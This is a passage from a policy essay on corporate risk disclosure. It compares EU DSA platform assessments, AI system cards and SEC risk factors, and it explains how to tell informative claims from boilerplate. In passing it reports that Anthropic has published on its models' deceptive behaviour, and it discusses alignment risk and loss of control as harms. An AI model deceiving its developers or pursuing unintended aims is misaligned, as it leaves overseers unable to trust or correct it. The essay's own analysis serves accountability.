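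New laws haven't yet raised the overall grades. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Over the same period, the first four weakened or dropped promises to stop if they came close to a danger line. Of the eight companies the Institute graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, one received a higher grade, three received the same grade and four received a lower one. This is consistent with the prediction, since California's law requires a framework but leaves most of its content to the company. It is weak evidence, though, because the reviewers also considered matters such as military contracts, which may have lowered some grades.

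The reporting standard for chemical and biological tests allows a cleaner experiment. Researchers could score the three developers' new reports against its criteria and compare the results with those from spring 2025. They would also need to score the cybersecurity tests in both years' reports against equivalent criteria. If reporting improved much more for chemical and biological tests than for cybersecurity tests, the standard would be a likely cause. If both improved equally, developers were probably just getting better at writing system cards.

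### Reasons to expect the same faults

For both kinds of document, the company that profits from the product decides which risks to discuss, what counts as serious and which results to publish. A careful company can still do this well, but it has little reason to look hardest for problems where it expects to find the worst ones.

Open-ended duties make this easier. According to Hacker and colleagues, critics of the DSA object that its open-ended list of risks lets platforms negotiate what it means. Critics of the AI Act have warned of "risk theatre", in which companies appear to govern risk although nobody has settled which risks they must control. Hacker and colleagues also discuss work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who argue that a computer scientist, a lawyer and a social scientist can each model the same systemic risk competently and reach incompatible results, and that the regulator has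 no agreed way to choose between them. A company can then pick the approach that suits it without being dishonest.

Platforms and AI developers also have a legal incentive to be vague, since a regulator can quote a platform's admission against it, and a precise promise is easier for a developer to break than a vague one.

xAI shows how a precise threshold can disappear even without a lawsuit. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which, according to Stelling and colleagues, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but a reader of the final version alone would never know that the model had crossed a line the company once proposed.

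### Reasons to expect something better

AI developers can test a model before release and let others repeat the test, which platforms can rarely do. But only AI21 Labs and IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests.

Some developers also publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic has reported on its models' deceptive behaviour, and Google has reported on the effects of its training error. Platforms' risk assessments seldom contain anything comparable. Still, readers see only the bad results a company chose to publish. A developer may gain a reputation for honesty by disclosing a striking problem in a laboratory test while saying little about harm to its customers.

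Competition on safety could in principle reward better documents. The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask how the developer trained and tested it, which ordinary users seldom do. The big developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a very high one, which would mean that concern for reputation prevents the worst documents but doesn't produce the best.

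The strongest objection to the comparison is that the gravest AI harms are rare or have never occurred. The Commission could buy chargers on Temu, test them and count the failures, but nobody can measure the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic that way. Even if researchers could safely observe an event, they would need about three million trials without an occurrence to be 95% confident that it happens less than once in a million trials.

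A developer that reports no measured outcome for loss of control may have nothing to measure. The same omission would be much harder to excuse for spam or unsafe toys. The first and third predictions could therefore come true for AI documents even if the developers haven't behaved like the platforms. A fair test should concentrate on harms that are common enough to count, such as successful jailbreaks, dangerous advice to people in distress, or emotional dependence on a chatbot. For rare catastrophes, a better test is whether the developer's argument is explicit enough for an expert to find any mistake in it.

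The platform record is therefore a good guide to how AI companies will write about everyday harms and how hired compliance reviewers will treat them. It is a much poorer guide to tests of dangerous abilities, where developers have better methods than the platforms, and to loss of control, where nobody has good methods yet.

### When ChatGPT's first assessment will appear

ChatGPT will be the most direct test, because OpenAI must now write, for an AI product, the kind of risk assessment required of large platforms. The dates follow from four articles of the DSA.

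| Date | Event | Article |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2026 | The Commission designates ChatGPT | 33 |
| End of December 2026 | The extra duties apply and OpenAI must have completed its first assessment | 33 and 34 |
| Early 2027 | OpenAI sends the assessment to regulators | 42 |
| End of December 2027 | The second yearly assessment and the first audit report are due | 34 and 37 |
| End of January 2028 | OpenAI's reply to the auditor is due | 37 |
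| End of March 2028 | Deadline for publication | 42 |

The exact dates depend on when OpenAI received the Commission's decision. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December 2026 as the compliance deadline, while the European Commission writes "by January 2027". The later dates assume that the auditor uses all the time allowed. The three months for publication start when OpenAI receives the audit report, so if the auditor finished in October 2027, the documents would be public by January 2028. OpenAI can also publish its assessment earlier.

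The public might never see the assessment that OpenAI is completing this month. The Commission wants companies to publish their latest assessment, which by March 2028 will be OpenAI's second, but the auditor will probably have examined the first. If OpenAI published only what the Commission requires, readers would get an auditor's opinion on a document they couldn't read. OpenAI could avoid this by publishing both assessments, as a few platforms did in 2024.

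OpenAI's assessment of advertising will be one test of the prediction about misuse. According to PPC Land, ChatGPT began showing adverts to some European users in August 2026, selected at first by the conversation's topic, the user's general location and the type of device. Article 34 requires OpenAI to consider how its advertising system affects each risk. If the assessment deals mainly with fraudulent advertisers, it will support the prediction. It will count against the prediction if OpenAI measures how people respond to adverts shown beside conversations about debt or illness, and reports what it changed as a result.

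The auditor's opinion will test the prediction about reviewers. It would repeat the pattern of the platform audits if the auditor confirmed that OpenAI has documented its method and asked for clearer paperwork. The pattern would break if the auditor examined whether ChatGPT encourages emotional dependence and disagreed with OpenAI's rating where the evidence required it.

Readers will also be able to compare the assessment with the system cards OpenAI published in the same period, which describe much the same technology for researchers and customers rather than for regulators and auditors. If the system cards contain measured results and the assessment contains mostly procedures, the likely cause is how companies respond to the DSA and its audits, not a general reluctance at OpenAI to publish evidence. If both contain measured results, AI developers may keep their habit of reporting them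 when they come under platform regulation, and the platform record will have been too pessimistic a guide.

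## Telling an informative report from boilerplate: a worked example

Suppose a risk assessment contains the sentence "We take safety extremely seriously and invest in industry-leading safeguards." This may be true, but a company that managed its risks badly would write it too. A statement is informative to the extent that a well-run company would be more likely to make it than a badly run one, and boilerplate is text that both would write about equally often.

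### How far a sentence should change a reader's mind

Statisticians express this difference as a likelihood ratio, which here is the chance that a well-run company would write a sentence divided by the chance that a badly run one would. The percentages below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often either kind of company writes particular sentences.

In a hypothetical group of 100 well-run companies and 100 badly run ones, a company picked at random has a 50% chance of being well run. If 95 of the well-run companies and 90 of the badly run ones write that they take safety seriously, a company that writes this has a 51% chance of being well run (95 out of 185).

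Now take a sentence like "Outside reviewers found that 4% of scam adverts got past our filter, down from 11% last year." If 80 of the good companies but only 20 of the bad ones could truthfully write this, then 80 of the 100 companies that write it are good, and the chance that the company is good rises to 80%.

| What the reader finds | Good companies | Bad companies | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the company is good |
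|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general assurance | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| A measured result | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| No measured result, where most good companies publish one | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 20% |
| No measured result, where hardly anyone publishes one | 90% | 99% | 0.91 | 48% |

The reader's initial estimate also matters. A reader who first gave the company a 20% chance would move to 50% after reading the measured result.

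Additional general assurances add very little, because a company that writes one usually writes the others too. After reading ten of them, the reader should still put the chance close to 51%. If the ten were independent of each other, together they would raise it from 50% to 63%.

The second row assumes that companies report truthfully. If half of the 80 bad companies that couldn't honestly report the result reported it anyway, 60 bad companies would make the claim along with the 80 good ones, and the chance that a company making it is good would be only 57%. Outside checks and penalties for false statements therefore help make a reported number informative.

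The last two rows show that a missing figure counts against a company only if a good company would normally have published it, and counts more if the company clearly had it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) found such cases in *Measuring Risk 2* (2026), which compares the EU risk assessments of Snap and YouTube with documents from American lawsuits. Both companies had used behavioural data and users' own reports to study late-night use, lost sleep and regret, but very little of this work appears in their assessments. Snap's assessment mentions Family Center, its main safety tool, more than 40 times. According to KGI, the lawsuit documents indicate that only 0.33% of teenage users had enrolled. The tool may help the families who use it, but the assessment doesn't show how few they are.

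### Questions to ask about a claim

Readers can't look up the real percentages, but these questions help them guess whether a badly run company could have written the same thing:

- Is the claim about this product, or would it fit any competitor?
- Could someone show that it is false?
- Does it give a rate, with the total behind it?
- Does it report anything unfavourable?
- Does it say what would change the company's decision?
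- Did an outsider see the evidence?

Asking the first question would have shown that Temu relied on general information about online shopping, which was one of its faults. The third question is a short version of the test for a safeguard, which also requires a baseline, a comparison and a sampling method.

Corrections are a sign that a claim passes the second question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 begins with a list of changes made after publication. One lowers a test score from 70.7% to 70.6%, a trivial correction that was possible only because Anthropic had published a definite number. Another adds the word "frontier" to the description of an earlier promise about "all future models", which Anthropic said was to match the promise's original wording. The new wording covers fewer models, and readers can see the change in the list.

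A company's answer to the fifth question can also change over time. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, examined Anthropic's new description of the threat from novel biological and chemical weapons. The old wording was about a model that could significantly help people who want such weapons. The new wording requires the model to "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning that of world-leading specialists. Mowshowitz considers this threshold harder to reach and the policy therefore weaker. Anthropic's policy called the change a revision, but its *System Card* (2026) for the model called it a clarification. Someone who read only the system card would have had little reason to compare the two wordings.

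### TikTok and Anthropic

The first passage to mark is TikTok's claim, in its 2026 risk assessment, that 75.7 million videos were labelled as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir questioned this claim.

The second comes from the opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June. Anthropic wrote that the model poses "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Alignment risk is the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

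| Question | TikTok | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| About this product? | Yes | Yes |
| Could someone show it is false? | Yes, with TikTok's records | The comparison, yes; "very low", hardly |
| A rate with its total? | Only a share of the labels, not of AI-generated videos | No |
| Anything unfavourable? | No | Yes, the risk has risen |
| What would change the decision? | Not stated | Not stated |
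| Did an outsider see the evidence? | Not stated | Not stated |

These marks apply only to the two passages, so a reader should look for a missing answer in the rest of the document before faulting either company for leaving it out.

TikTok's claim is precise, but without the total number of AI-generated videos it is nearly useless for judging how well the labelling works. It does show that TikTok runs a labelling system on a large scale.

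Anthropic's sentence is less precise but more informative. Readers learn little from the first half, because almost any developer would describe the risk from a model it had just released as very low. They learn more from the second half, because a company that only wanted to reassure people could have left it out. Its inclusion is slight evidence that Anthropic is being candid and that Sonnet 5 is less safe than earlier Sonnet models.

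However, Anthropic risked fairly little by admitting this. Sonnet 5 is more capable than earlier Sonnet models, so one would expect some increase in risk, and Anthropic points out in the same summary that it makes other models that are more capable still. Anthropic also doesn't say how large the increase is, so the sentence would be true whether the risk grew by a tenth or became ten times as high.

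Less than a month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stated that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". This statement is harder to use because Anthropic may have found new properties that it did not consider concerning. Readers would need to know how it decided what was concerning and how hard it had searched.

### TikTok's claim rewritten

TikTok's passage is the weaker of the two. In the version below, only the 75.7 million figure and its dates are real. The university team, the promise and the other figures are invented.

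> We labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026. To estimate how many we missed, we drew 20,000 video views at random in March 2026. Reviewers judged that 1,500 of them showed AI-generated videos, and 930 of those, or 62%, carried a label. A year earlier the share was 70%. We wrongly labelled 1% of the other videos. A university team drew its own sample and estimated that 59% of AI-generated videos carried a label. If our estimate is still below 70% in March 2027, we will ask every creator about AI before each upload.

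The 62% result is unimpressive and worse than the year before. The passage would still make TikTok look better run than the original does, because a platform that had never measured its labelling couldn't honestly write it. The two samples are also close enough to support each other, and in a year anyone could check whether TikTok had kept its promise.

The rewrite is only about a hundred words long. Doing the work would take TikTok much more effort than describing it, since reviewers would have to judge 20,000 videos.

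### What happened to American companies' risk factors

Since 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports. These "risk factors" long predate the DSA's assessments, so researchers have had time to study whether a legal duty to write about risk produces specific text.

It has often produced generic text. Four law professors, Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati, Xuan Liu and Adam Pritchard, studied what 3,000 companies wrote about Covid-19 from 2020 to 2023. *Boilerplate Risk Factors*, a commentary by the law firm Allen Matkins, quotes their finding of "follow the leader" copying, in which companies repeated what the first ones had written. IRRCi, a research institute for investors, found in a review it sent to the SEC that companies mostly used vague language. Specific statements about how they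 were reducing a risk or how it had changed were often only a few words or a sentence long.

The main explanation is legal. American law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if the forecasts came with meaningful warnings. A long list of risks can supply those warnings. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST 2022) describes a study of companies that published risk factors only once the law required it. These companies then gave investors more forecasts, because their managers thought the new warnings lowered the risk of a lawsuit.

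Courts and officials also gave companies little reason to be specific. Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu studied the SEC's letters to companies and court decisions from 2005 to 2015 on whether to dismiss lawsuits over misleading forecasts. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, they found that judges and officials were less likely to fault standardised risk factors. The SEC officially wants specific, concise text, but it rarely asked a company to remove a generic risk.

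Before the 2005 rule, companies that faced more lawsuits wrote more informative risk factors than others did. That difference disappeared once every company had to write them. A mandate can therefore make silent companies disclose a minimum, but it can also give more open companies less reason to go beyond it.

On the whole, though, mandatory risk factors do reflect the risks of the particular company, and investors give more weight to the more specific disclosures. IRRCi also found that cybersecurity was an exception to the vague language. After investors and policymakers became worried about it, companies began to describe the extent of the risk, its effects and how they managed it. Platforms responded similarly to the Commission's guidelines on minors, although some did little more than cite them.

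The comparison has limits, because a company disclosing a risk factor only has to warn investors, whereas a platform must also assess the risk and show that its safeguards are suitable. The European Commission has also treated generic text more harshly than American officials did. If the decision against Temu survives the appeal, platforms' lawyers will have a reason to ask for more specific assessments. California's SB 53 creates a weaker incentive to be specific, because it still leaves companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

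### The costs of being specific

Specific reports can become very long, but length is a poor sign of substance. ECNL (2026) found that the platform assessments it reviewed were each over 100 pages long but lacked enough detail to answer some central questions about fundamental rights. Companies could make room for evidence by cutting general descriptions of their values and policies.

The SEC has tried another remedy, requiring companies whose risk factors run to more than 15 pages to add a summary of up to two pages. The American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?* describes a study that compares this summary with links from each risk to the related figures in the accounts. A platform could likewise link each risk rating to the measurements behind it, so readers could check a rating without searching the whole report.

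Legal exposure is a more serious drawback of publishing a bad result, since opponents can quote it, but regulators can also punish a company for leaving it out. Slaughter and May report that the Commission regards a failure to assess risks properly as a particularly serious breach. Regulators could encourage disclosure by reducing fines for companies that disclosed a problem before anyone else found it. If they punish every admission instead, well-run companies will also stop publishing bad results, and readers will no longer be able to distinguish them from badly run ones.

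Some details would help attackers. A developer can withhold the wording that got past its filters and still report that 12 of 500 attempts succeeded. It can usually publish more once it has fixed the weakness. Publishing even the rate alone is somewhat risky, since criminals might move to a platform that admits to missing half of all scam adverts. That is a reason to delay the figure or give a range, but users also need to know that the platform misses so many.

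Companies can also learn to satisfy a metric without reducing the harm. In the invented TikTok example, the platform could raise the share of labelled AI-generated videos from 62% to 82% by making its detector less strict. In the sample of 20,000, that would add 300 correct labels, but if the rate of wrong labels also rose from 1% to 5%, it would add 740 wrong ones. Publishing both rates would reveal this, and having an outsider choose the sample makes it harder to game the metric in other ways. Developers could game reporting standards such as STREAM (ChemBio) similarly, by writing reports that meet the criteria without improving their tests.

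The questions for readers have the same weakness. If companies learned that readers look for unfavourable results, badly run ones could add a harmless confession to every chapter. Such confessions would then be as common in bad reports as in good ones, and would not help readers tell them apart. A reader should ask whether the admission could have harmed the company.

### Redactions

A company has a good reason to black out a passage if publishing it would do specific harm, for example by revealing an unfixed security hole, the number of reports that triggers an automatic block, or details that identify a victim. Embarrassment is not a good reason. One test is whether the company would have hidden the same figure if it had been flattering. A platform that publishes its success rate for spam but redacts the one for fraud needs to explain the difference.

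The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has taken a similar view. A journalist asked for X's risk assessment, and the Commission relied on a general presumption that it could keep such reports secret. The Ombudsman called this maladministration and recommended that the Commission examine the report itself and release as much as possible. X had meanwhile published the report with redactions. According to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*, the Ombudsman wanted the Commission to consider releasing even the passages X had redacted, and to explain any refusal. The Commission did not follow the recommendation. When closing the case, the European Ombudsman (2026) rejected the presumption because the DSA requires these reports to be made public eventually.

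A report without redactions isn't necessarily more open. In the first public round, only TikTok and X visibly blacked out text, and most other platforms seemed to have published everything. According to Albert, those platforms may have wanted to be transparent, or their reports may have been so vague that they contained almost nothing worth hiding.

A redacted report can still be informative if the company replaces what it removes with something less exact. For example, a platform could write: "Our systems miss between 2% and 5% of known abuse images. We have withheld the exact rate and the detection method because they would help people avoid detection. Our auditor has checked both." The figures are invented, but if a badly run platform would miss 20% or more, readers could tell the two platforms apart almost as well from the range as from the exact rate.

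The company should also state what kind of evidence it removed and whether any of it points against the published conclusion. An outsider who has read the full text can confirm this, as METR did when it reported that companies had removed nothing important to its findings. If the reason for a cut is temporary, such as a security hole that is not yet fixed, the company can give a date by which it will publish the passage.
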